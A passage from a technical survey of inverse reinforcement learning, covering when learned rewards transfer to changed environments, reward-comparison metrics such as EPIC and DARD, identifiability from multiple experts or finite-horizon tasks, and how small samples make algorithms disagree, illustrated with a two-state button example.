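In the earlier taxi example, a change of just one percentage point in the chance of reaching the station allowed the expected reward for turning left to take any value.

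The theorem applies to anything an observer could calculate from action values, including the policies of all three behavioural models. Skalse and Abate show that even if the environment changes in only one state, the learned and true rewards are not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies.

All this requires a reward that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change it, and the theorem no longer applies. In the button example, the freedom that matters then shrinks from four arbitrary rewards to the single number c, but c alone can decide where the agent settles. Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, a state-action reward still allows every kind of shaping, because the state and action determine the next state.

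They also warn that this restriction is an assumption about the demonstrator. A programmer designing a task can always replace a next-state reward with a simpler one by adding states that record what just happened. An observer may have no data about such states, and would then be assuming that the demonstrator doesn't care about the differences they record.

### A changed discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for the discount factor. If shaping the reward with one discount factor doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, then rewards that fit the same behaviour can have different optimal policies under any other discount factor. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state, since the agent then never has to choose between a reward now and a reward later.

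This is because shaping terms that cancel under one discount factor do not fully cancel under another, as in the earlier example with factors of 0.9 and 0.89. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state and action would not help, because the rewards in that example already met that restriction.

Compatible rewards can still share an optimal policy after the discount factor changes. With the original button wiring, always going to A is optimal under all three rewards for any discount factor above zero. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every compatible reward, but particular algorithms may still return rewards that share an optimal policy.

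### When a state-only reward transfers

If the learned reward differs from the true reward only by a constant added to every reward, it still ranks policies correctly when the transitions or the discount factor change, provided the process never ends. In any such environment, the constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

AIRL with a state-only reward is designed for this. Fu and colleagues' guarantee requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, that the environment link its states closely enough, and that the demonstrator follow the MCE model. In the two-state environment, the last three conditions hold for the 80% demonstrator. If the true reward also depends only on the state, c must be 0, and the learned reward correctly leads the agent to A after the swap.

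However, we can't tell from the recordings whether the first condition holds, because a state-only reward fits this demonstrator perfectly either way. A bad fit can sometimes show that the condition fails, but a good fit is little evidence that it holds. Suppose the true reward is the log-policy reward, which depends only on the button. After the swap, an agent in A that follows the state-only reward stays there, which is worth −16.1 under the true reward, whereas pressing button 1 would have been worth −2.2.

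In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) cite their earlier proof that, without such conditions, a learned reward transfers exactly to a "full-dimensional" set of environments if and only if the data identify the reward up to a constant. A set is full-dimensional if it contains some choice of transition probabilities and all others sufficiently close to it. Exact transfer to all environments near a given one is therefore as hard as exact transfer to every environment. An observer can identify the reward up to a constant by restricting the class of rewards or by watching demonstrators with the same reward in several environments.

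Exact transfer is unrealistic with finite data, so they define approximate transfer. A reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if, in each of them, the optimal policy for the learned reward has a value within ε of the best possible under the true reward, including the bonus for randomness. They prove that demonstrations from a single environment can be enough for approximate transfer if the transition probabilities change only slightly.

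Skalse and Abate rule out any useful guarantee for changes of any size. Their result appears to differ from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's because the two papers allow different rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a bounded set of rewards that don't depend on the next state, which limits the damage shaping can do. If 1% of an action's probability moves from one state to another, and Φ differs by 5 between the two, the leftover is 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.045 per step. Skalse and Abate allow Φ to be as large as necessary. For someone who knows roughly how large the true rewards are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's more optimistic result is probably more relevant.

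*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem in terms of sensitivity. If changing the reward in some direction does not affect the optimal policy in the demonstrator's environment, the demonstrations contain no information about that direction. An error in that direction does no harm until someone uses the reward in an environment where changes in that direction do affect the optimal policy.

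When actions barely affect the next state, the learned reward can be nearly as unreliable as when they have no effect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the demonstrator earns 1 in the second state and nothing in the first. The observer watches the demonstrator in one environment where actions have no effect and another where a single action in a single state changes the chance of the next state by β. For any positive β, perfect knowledge of both policies would identify the reward up to a constant. But if β is small, the negative of the true reward fits the first policy exactly and the second almost exactly. An agent that follows this negative reward in a third environment loses about 4.81 in value. Both rewards depend only on the state, so the usual restriction to state-only rewards would not have excluded the wrong one.

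### Comparing rewards with EPIC

Researchers who know the true reward often test a learned one by training a new policy on it and measuring how much true reward that policy earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can miss errors that matter in other environments. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward puts C above B. An agent trained on it still goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

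Their alternative, EPIC, compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

The capital letters S, A and S' stand for states and actions that the researcher draws independently at random. If shaping lowers every reward in state s by Φ(s), it lowers the average that the formula subtracts by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and scale on the sample, and 1 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly negatively correlated.

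The three rewards for the 80% demonstrator show how much the choice of transitions matters. The next table gives their EPIC distances when S, A and S' are uniform.

| Transitions in the sample | Log-policy and smallest-norm | Log-policy and state-only | Smallest-norm and state-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those possible before the swap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those possible after the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All of them equally | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

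A researcher who sampled only the old transitions would find no difference between the three rewards. On the new transitions, the state-only reward is the exact opposite of the other two. Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling broadly across all plausible transitions.

With such a sample, a small distance does give some assurance about new environments. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from following one reward's optimal policy when the other reward is the true one is at most

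16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither optimal policy ever makes a transition more than K times as often as it appears in the sample. The bound holds whatever the transition probabilities, as long as the sample covers the transitions that these policies make. A large distance doesn't imply a large loss, however. If the new environment ignores the agent's actions, every policy does equally well.

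The main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in one maze and then moved the wall so that policies trained in the first maze would run into it. For each reward, they trained new policies in both mazes, with nine runs each. The distances in the table use a mixture of random and expert movements.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the first maze | Return with the wall moved |
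|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true reward values | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

In both mazes, rewards a small distance from the true reward worked well and those a large distance away worked badly. The state-only version of AIRL learned a reward closer to the true one than the other version did, but it was still far off.

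The AIRL results are hard to interpret as a failure of transfer, because new policies trained on the learned rewards did badly even in the original maze. The policies that AIRL trained alongside those rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05 there, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions those policies made but not for the ones a new policy makes while learning. In an idealised limit with perfect optimisation, every compatible reward would work in the original maze, so this experiment is better evidence about training in practice than about what unlimited data leave undetermined.

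They also built a reward designed to make their own method give a misleading result. It matched the true reward except near a distant "mirage" state, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on expert movements alone and 0.40 when measured on the mixture of movements.

### A distance that avoids impossible transitions

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it uses the rewards of many transitions that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) argues that a learned reward is likely to be arbitrary for transitions unlike anything in its training data. The paper's distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are possible or nearly so. The rest of the calculation is the same as EPIC's.

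"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests the idea with a reward that is correct, up to shaping, for feasible transitions and random noise for all others. In an environment where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true one was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Policies trained on this reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward.

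In a second environment, where a simulated robot arm reaches for a target, the two measures ranked a pair of learned rewards in opposite orders. The distances were computed on transitions from random actions, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| Source of the reward | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Regression on shaped reward values | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
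| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

DARD correctly ranked the regression reward as closer to the true reward, but the gap between 0.050 and 0.064 is a poor indicator of how much worse the other reward's policy would be. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when nearby transitions all have similar rewards, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Gleave and colleagues' maze is one such case.

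DARD assumes that the transitions stay roughly the same, so it loses the protection against changed environments that EPIC was meant to provide. With the original wiring, it would give a distance of 0 between any two of the three button rewards. With either measure, a researcher who wants to know how a reward will behave on new transitions still has to evaluate it on those transitions, where the learned values may mean very little.

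### Moving a reward to a different robot

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer by learning rewards from a simulated four-legged "ant" and using them to train a disabled version of it, which moves differently. Each algorithm learned from a single expert trajectory. The first row of results comes from training on the transferred reward. The second row comes from running the algorithms directly on the disabled ant with the original ant's demonstration.

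| What moved to the disabled ant | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | Zeng and colleagues' method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned reward | −1.04 | 130.3 | 156.45 | 187.69 | 320.15 |
| The demonstration | −11.78 | −5.39 | 188.85 | 221.51 | 320.15 |

The two best methods, f-IRL and Zeng and colleagues' own, both learned state-only rewards. Zeng and colleagues argue that such rewards depend less on how the original robot moves, and they attribute IQ-Learn's failure to a reward tied to the original dynamics. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out others, because the experiment didn't include a state-action version of their method. The methods had only one trajectory to learn from, so too little data may also explain some of the gap to the true reward. For the two best methods, learning a new reward on the disabled ant worked better than reusing the old one.

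More recent experiments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* let the algorithm choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates the task. The algorithm then learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations the other methods needed, and its rewards worked best of all those tested in environments it had never seen.

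## What extra information makes the algorithms agree

The rewards that fit the 80% demonstrator predict different behavior after someone swaps the buttons, so watching the demonstrator again after the swap would show which prediction is right. It would also help to observe choices made with a different discount factor, or in a task that ends after a known number of steps. The table gives the chance that an MCE demonstrator with each reward presses button 1, which led to A before the swap.

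| Reward | Original environment | Discount factor 0.5 | Buttons swapped | Last step of a task that ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Smallest-norm | 80% | 75% | 54% | 68% |
| State-only | 80% | 68% | 20% | 50% |

An algorithm that had to fit both the original recordings and any one of the other columns could return at most one of these three rewards.

### A second environment or discount factor

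Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators can be enough. They assume that both follow the MCE model with the same reward and a known λ, but have different discount factors or act in different environments. The formula for compatible rewards then applies to each of them:

r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')]

r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')].

The left-hand sides are equal, so subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

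v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

The observer knows everything on the right. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. If there are two solutions, the differences between them, w₁ and w₂, satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')] for every state s and action a.

This equation always has constant solutions. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution has a constant w₁ or a constant w₂. The observer then knows one value function up to a constant, so the formula gives the reward up to a constant. They prove that, for such a pair, if any reward fits both demonstrators, it is unique up to a constant.

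In the two-state environment, changing the discount factor alone is enough. Let D₁ = w₁(A) − w₁(B) and D₂ = w₂(A) − w₂(B). Comparing the equations for two current states with the same next state gives D₁ = D₂. Comparing the equations for two next states with the same current state gives γ₁D₁ = γ₂D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, D₁ and D₂ must both be zero, so w₁ and w₂ are constant.

Cao and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with ten states and five actions, starting the same optimiser from six random points. Given one exact policy, at γ = 0.95, the runs reproduced that policy almost perfectly but did not find the true reward. When they were also given a second policy, at γ = 0.25, they consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

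The method depends on the two demonstrators having the same reward. Suppose the demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 goes to A 60% of the time from both states. One reward then fits both demonstrators exactly. It gives 2.45 more per step for being in A than for being in B, and 0.82 less for pressing button 1 than for pressing button 2. If one demonstrator actually likes A less than the other does, this reward describes neither of them, and no one could detect the mistake from the recordings.

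### Why a small difference is not enough in practice

In theory, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 identify the reward as well as 0.9 and 0.5 do. In practice they are much worse. For demonstrators who behave the same way in both states, the equations reduce to

v(A) − v(B) = (log-odds at γ₁ − log-odds at γ₂) / (γ₁ − γ₂),

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of going to A divided by the chance of going to B. Suppose the observer's estimate of the second demonstrator's log-odds is wrong by 0.01, which is about 0.16 percentage points when the chance is 80%. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, this changes v(A) − v(B) by 0.025. With 0.9 and 0.89, it changes it by 1, which is most of the 1.54 that separates the state-only reward from the log-policy reward.

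The linear system is nearly singular in the second case, so a large change in the unknowns can barely affect the equations. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this by the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest, since the constant functions always make the smallest zero. In the two-state environment, the ratio is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and 360 for 0.9 and 0.89.

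Errors in the transition probabilities matter too. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on how large these errors can be before the observer can no longer be sure that the true environments identify the reward. If the estimated matrices are the ones in the example, the bound is 0.18 for the pair 0.9 and 0.5, but only 0.004 for the pair 0.9 and 0.89. (It applies to the spectral norm of the error in each action's transition matrix.)

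### Several experts

Rolland and colleagues also turn the value-distinguishing condition into a computable test. They put the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ into one matrix and show that two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The test extends to any number of experts. If the experts differ only in their discount factors, a simpler matrix is enough. It is formed by subtracting one action's transition matrix from each of the others and stacking the results, and it must have rank n − 1. The same condition decides whether a single expert identifies a state-only reward, assuming that such a reward fits. The condition fails in the earlier environment where the agent always alternates between day and night states, so a second expert with a different discount factor would not reveal a bonus for daytime there.

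Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts the observer watches. A taxi driver may enjoy sunshine but cannot change the weather, so a bonus for sunny days doesn't affect the driver's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant if part of the state evolves on its own in this way, even when it evolves differently in each environment.

This ambiguity may do no harm. The rewards compatible with the observed experts provably all lead to an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if observing another expert there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. In a simulated grid with random wind, observing four experts who faced different wind distributions narrowed the set so far that a fifth would have added nothing. A reward fitted to the four was not the true reward, but it still produced the optimal policy under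 new wind.

Knowing the right features can remove the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the required 799. But when the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data determined all three weights exactly. This result depends on the assumption that nothing else matters to the firm.

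### Experiments the observer chooses

An optimal demonstrator reveals less in each environment, but an observer who can design the environments can still recover the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. Their algorithm has two stages:

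1. Put the states into pairs. In each state, let the agent either stay for ever or move to the other state of the pair. The agent's choice shows which state is better. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the agent is nearly indifferent.

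If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, an agent who is indifferent at α = 0.7 must value the state at 0.3. Each experiment halves the range of possible values, and one experiment can test all the states at once. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

This recovers the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which is all that an optimal agent's choices can reveal. Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity *representational* unidentifiability, as opposed to *experimental* unidentifiability, which better experiments can remove. The observer also has to assume that the reward is not constant, since an indifferent agent might act like one with preferences.

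Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an experimenter could control transitions so completely. When the experimenter can choose only from a limited set of environments, they propose picking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards, then repeating. They tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the inferred reward was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square, even with the best of many combinations of maze and penalty weight.

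### Tasks that end

A demonstrator who knows when a task will end provides similar information without a second environment. The choice on the last step depends only on the immediate reward, because no steps follow, while earlier choices also depend on where the action leads. Comparing the last choice with earlier ones separates the two influences, provided that the reward does not change over time.

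Take the two-state environment with λ = 1 and no reward for where the agent finishes. On the last step, the log-odds of going to A are r(s, A) − r(s, B), writing A and B for the two actions. One step earlier they are

r(s, A) − r(s, B) + 0.9(v(A) − v(B)),

where v is the value of each state on the last step. If the demonstrator goes to A 80% of the time on the earlier step but only 50% on the last, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0. The difference v(A) − v(B) is then 1.39/0.9 = 1.54, which identifies the state-only reward up to a constant.

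Cao and colleagues use this idea to generalise a 2021 result by Kuno Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon for deterministic environments. They require that the agent can reach every state from the start in the same number of steps. Under this condition, the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment has *full action-rank*. Each possible sequence of actions gives a list of the discounted number of visits to each state, and full action-rank means that these lists span n dimensions, where n is the number of states.

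For a two-step task that starts in A, the possible lists are (1.9, 0) and (1, 0.9). Neither is a multiple of the other, so two steps are enough. In the day-and-night environment, no horizon is long enough.

The observer must also know how the agent values its final position. Suppose the true reward is the state-only one, but the agent also gets 1.54 more for finishing in A than in B, like a taxi driver who wants to end a shift near home. The agent then goes to A 80% of the time on every step, including the last. Every algorithm that assumes the final position is worth nothing will infer the log-policy reward, so an observer who uses one will mistake the agent's preference for being in A for a preference for button 1.

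### Rewards with few changes or few features

If the reward can change at every step, many more reward functions remain possible for a task that ends. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow these down by assuming that the reward is simple in one of two ways.

One assumption is that the reward rarely changes. An algorithm based on this assumption works backwards from the end, keeping one constant reward for as long as it fits the policy and starting a new one only when no single reward fits. This provably finds the smallest possible number of changes. It doesn't guarantee a unique reward, because several constant rewards may fit the same period and the algorithm may pick any of them.

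Small errors in the estimated policy can hide the changes. On a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five changes, the algorithm found all five when it had the exact policy. With estimated policies, it had to allow for error, so a simpler reward often fitted well enough. It found 3.5 changes on average from a million recordings and needed eight million to find all five every time.

The other assumption is that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features. A matrix of the rewards with one column per step then has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values. In their test, the true features were a home square and a water square, and the recovered rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour even in grids with new walls or sticky squares. The features themselves remain ambiguous, since many pairs of features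 can produce the same rewards. The researchers had to use the true features to align the recovered ones before comparing the two.

A preference for sparse rewards does not always single out one reward, even when the reward is constant over time. For the 80% demonstrator, compatible rewards have at most two zero entries, and six have exactly two. One of these gives 1.54 for being in A and nothing in B, while another gives 1.39 for pressing button 1 and nothing for button 2.

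### An action with a known reward

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually make the reward unique by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, that action is replacing the engine. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that fixing one action's reward in this way is enough.

Suppose λ = 1 and the known action b in each state has a reward of zero. The formula for compatible rewards then becomes

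V(s) = −log π(b|s) + γE[V(s')],

where s' is the state that follows action b. This is the value equation for an agent who always takes the known action and earns −log π(b|s) each time. It has exactly one solution, and putting that solution back into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

The answer depends entirely on which reward the observer sets to zero. All three rewards below fit the 80% demonstrator exactly. The last column gives the predicted chance of pressing button 1 after the swap.

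| Action declared to be worth zero | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B | Button 1 after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to B | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Moving to the other state | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 | 52% |
| Staying put | 0 | −13.86 | 13.86 | 0 | almost 100% |

If the true reward is the state-only one, the correct figure is 20%, and all three are wrong. Any number of algorithms could share one of these assumptions and agree on a false reward.

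Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", which is fair in the sense that it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. *Gradients can train reward models* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) likewise notes that one can choose the action and its reward arbitrarily without changing the optimal policy. But for the same reason, one can never tell from the recordings that the choice is wrong. The paper also presents learned rewards as a way to predict behaviour after the environment changes, and an arbitrary choice can make those predictions wrong.

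An error in the assumed reward of the chosen action is harmless if it is the same in every state. If replacing an engine always costs the same, setting that cost to zero shifts every reward by the same constant. If the true cost depends on the state, the error acts as shaping and can distort predictions in a new environment. A researcher therefore needs good reason to think that the action's reward is the same in every state, but does not need to know its exact value.

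Kang and colleagues build the assumption into their training objective. One term measures how well the model predicts the demonstrator's choices, and the other measures whether the known action has the declared reward. With unlimited data, both terms can reach their minimum together, so their relative weight doesn't affect the recovered reward, whereas the penalty in IQ-Learn does. The reward is unique only in the states that the demonstrator reaches.

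### Returning the whole set

An algorithm can also return the whole set of compatible reward functions instead of choosing one. Under the MCE model, the formula with the free function v describes this set. Two correct programs given the same policy, transition probabilities, γ and λ must return the same set, even without further assumptions about the reward.

For an optimal demonstrator, Kim and colleagues describe the set with linear constraints, an approach they trace to work by Metelli and colleagues in 2021 and 2023. A reward belongs to the set if some function v satisfies

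v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s')] for every state s and action a,

and the average of v over the starting states equals the demonstrator's expected return. The inequality ensures that no policy can earn more than v, and the equality means that the demonstrator earns that much.

A user can check whether a proposed reward belongs to the set, or find the lowest and highest values of a quantity across the set. For the 80% demonstrator, the difference in value between two policies in the original environment is the same for every reward in the set. But the chance of pressing button 1 after the swap could be anything between 0 and 100%, so the recordings are not enough to determine it. Extra knowledge narrows this range. If all reward values lie between −1 and 1, the chance must be between 14% and 88%.

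Sets of rewards are also easy to combine. Kim and colleagues' method for imperfect demonstrators keeps only the rewards that respect every demonstrator's suboptimality limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator tried. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its discounted time on other pairs, a limit below 0.002 is enough, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. If the set is empty, some assumption must be false, but an assumption can also be false when the set isn't empty, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and still leave others.

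The set does not show which of its rewards is most likely, but a robot needs a single policy to act on. The user cannot safely let a solver pick any reward from the set, because constant rewards satisfy all of Kim and colleagues' constraints. The user has to add a rule, such as their comparison with a bad baseline policy, or look for a policy that does acceptably well under every reward in the set. The user may also have to choose the limits on the demonstrators. When nobody knows these limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance, so two users with the same recordings could end up with different sets.

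## How small samples make the algorithms disagree

With unlimited data, an IRL algorithm can return a reward R whose predicted policy f(R) equals the observed policy. A small sample contains only action counts. By chance, an action may never appear, a state may be missing, or the counts may be inconsistent with every reward the algorithm considers. The algorithm still returns a reward, and its inductive bias can then affect even uses of that reward that are safe with unlimited data, such as ranking policies in the original environment.

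### An action that has not appeared yet

Suppose a demonstrator makes ten choices in state A of the two-state environment and goes to A every time. Let d be the gap between the two action values, so that going to A is worth d more than going to B. With β or λ equal to 1, both softmax models give this sample the probability

(1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ))¹⁰.

The probability that all ten choices are A is 4% for a gap of 1, 94% for a gap of 5 and 99.95% for a gap of 10. It keeps rising without reaching 100%, so no finite gap fits best, as with a demonstrator who never goes to B. With only ten choices, though, B may be missing by chance. If the true probability of going to A is 0.8, the true gap is 1.39, and all ten choices would still be A in 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of samples.

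A prior on the gap makes the answer finite. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the most probable gap satisfies

10/(1 + eᵈ) = d/σ².

The table gives the estimates for the four most likely samples of ten choices.

| Times the demonstrator went to A | Chance of this sample | Likelihood alone | Prior with σ = 1 | Prior with σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
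| 8 | 30% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 27% | 2.20 | 1.24 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 11% | infinite | 1.6 | 5.2 |

The wide prior determines most of the answer when an action is missing from the sample, and hardly matters otherwise. If an observer reports the posterior mean of the gap instead of its most probable value, the same ten choices give 1.7 with the narrow prior and 9.8 with the wide one.

These differences shrink toward zero with more data. If the demonstrator goes to A 80 times out of 100, the two priors give 1.31 and 1.39. At 800 out of 1,000, they give 1.38 and 1.39.

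Algorithms without a prior need something else to stop the gap from growing. With gradient ascent, the gap may stop growing only because the programmer ends the run. If the program starts with a gap of zero, adjusts the gap directly and takes steps of size 1 on the average log-likelihood, the gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000.

Another solution is to limit the size of the reward. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a Boltzmann-rational model with nonnegative feature weights that add up to 1. Suppose one feature marks being in A and the other marks being in B. The gap is then 0.9β(w_A − w_B), which cannot exceed 0.9β. With β = 2, ten out of ten gives weights of 1 and 0 and a gap of 1.8. As data accumulate, the weights settle at about 0.88 and 0.12, giving the correct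 gap of 1.39. With β = 1, the gap cannot exceed 0.9, so the algorithm never predicts more than 71%, however much data it gets.

When all ten choices are A, an algorithm that assumes an optimal demonstrator can still infer that going to A is better. But if the sample contains both actions, which happens 89% of the time, it infers that they are equally good. More data make the second conclusion more likely, although this demonstrator prefers A.

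### When noise rules out an exact fit

An algorithm may consider only rewards that depend on the current state, which predict the same action probabilities in A and in B. Suppose the demonstrator does go to A 80% of the time from both states. In a small sample, the two frequencies will still differ. For example, the demonstrator might go to A in 82 of 100 choices made in A and in 6 of 10 made in B.

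No reward of this kind reproduces both frequencies, so the answer depends on how the algorithm measures misfit:

| What the algorithm minimises | Estimated gap | Predicted chance of going to A |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss over all 110 choices | 1.39 | 80% |
| Squared error in the log-odds, with A and B weighted equally | 0.96 | 72% |
| Log loss, with A and B weighted equally | 0.90 | 71% |

The first method does best here because it gives less weight to the noisier frequency. All three estimates converge to 1.39 as both counts grow, because the assumption about the reward is true. When it is false, as with the earlier demonstrator who goes to A 80% of the time from A and 50% from B, the methods give different estimates even with unlimited data.

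Ratia and colleagues show that maximum likelihood weights each state by its share of the recorded choices, as in the first row. They compared it with two other methods in a grid world and a sailing simulator, and maximum likelihood always did best. One of the other methods was Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching, which minimises squared errors in the action probabilities. If some reward fits exactly, maximum likelihood and policy matching have the same best-fitting rewards with unlimited data, so in that case a difference between their objectives comes from the sample.

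### Rarely visited states

An optimal demonstrator may never visit some states, however much data we collect, but in a small sample even a random demonstrator misses some. An algorithm's predictions for unvisited states depend on how it relates one state to another.

The table uses the demonstrator who chooses "go to A" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The first sample has 100 short recordings, each showing one choice made in A, and 80 of those choices are "go to A". The second column gives the predicted chance of going to A from B for this sample, which contains no choices made in B. The third column gives the prediction after adding two recordings that start in B and both happen to show "go to A". The last column gives the limit for one endless recording.

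| How the algorithm treats B | No choices in B | Two choices in B, both "go to A" | Endless recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gap for each state, likelihood alone | any value | 100% | 50% |
| Separate gaps, Gaussian prior with σ = 1 on each | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| Separate gaps, penalty of half the squared difference between them | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| Reward depends only on the current state | 80% | 80% | 71% |

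The algorithm in the third row makes a simple smoothness assumption. Without choices from B, it predicts that the demonstrator will act there as in A, and it relies less on that assumption as evidence from B arrives. The algorithm in the last row starts with the same prediction, so the two can't be told apart by their predictions until there are choices from B. Its prediction never reaches 50%, because its feature set cannot represent a difference between the states.

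A neural network also generalizes from common states to rare ones, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. This generalization depends on the network's inputs, architecture and training procedure, so the bias it introduces is harder to state than a penalty or a list of features.

Some algorithms have an explicit rule for states without observations. Ratia and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts at random in them. This assumption does not affect their likelihood, which gives such states zero weight, but it would matter in a method that weights all states equally.

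Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Ng and Russell's linear programme to incomplete recordings. According to the appendices of the study's 2023 preprint, the adapted programme sets all transitions out of an undemonstrated state to zero, as if the process ended there, so the state is worth only its own reward. If a taxi driver heads for a bridge and the sample contains no choice made on the bridge, the programme has to attribute the move to a reward for being on the bridge, even if the driver only wanted to reach the other side.

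### Small errors in the policy, large errors in the reward

Even when every action appears in every state, the observed frequencies differ slightly from the policy's true probabilities. Skalse and Abate's result about tiny policy errors, mentioned earlier, is therefore relevant to every finite sample.

They call a model *separating* if any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. If this fails, two quite different rewards can produce nearly the same policy, and a small error is enough to confuse them. They prove that a model tolerates every error of size up to δ, with an error of at most ε in the reward, exactly when it is separating in this sense. (This assumes that the erroneous policy is still one that the model can produce.)

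Their Theorem 72 states that no continuous behavioural model is separating for any positive δ and any ε below 1, measured by STARC distance. Since 1 is the largest possible distance, this excludes every useful guarantee. A model is continuous if a sufficiently small change in the reward always causes a small change in the policy, which is true of the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models. The proof takes four steps:

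1. Take any reward R under which some policies are better than others.
2. Multiply it by a small positive number c and by −c. The results, cR and −cR, rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1 however small c is.
3. Make c so small that the two rewards are almost equal as numbers.
4. By continuity, the two predicted policies are then almost equal too.

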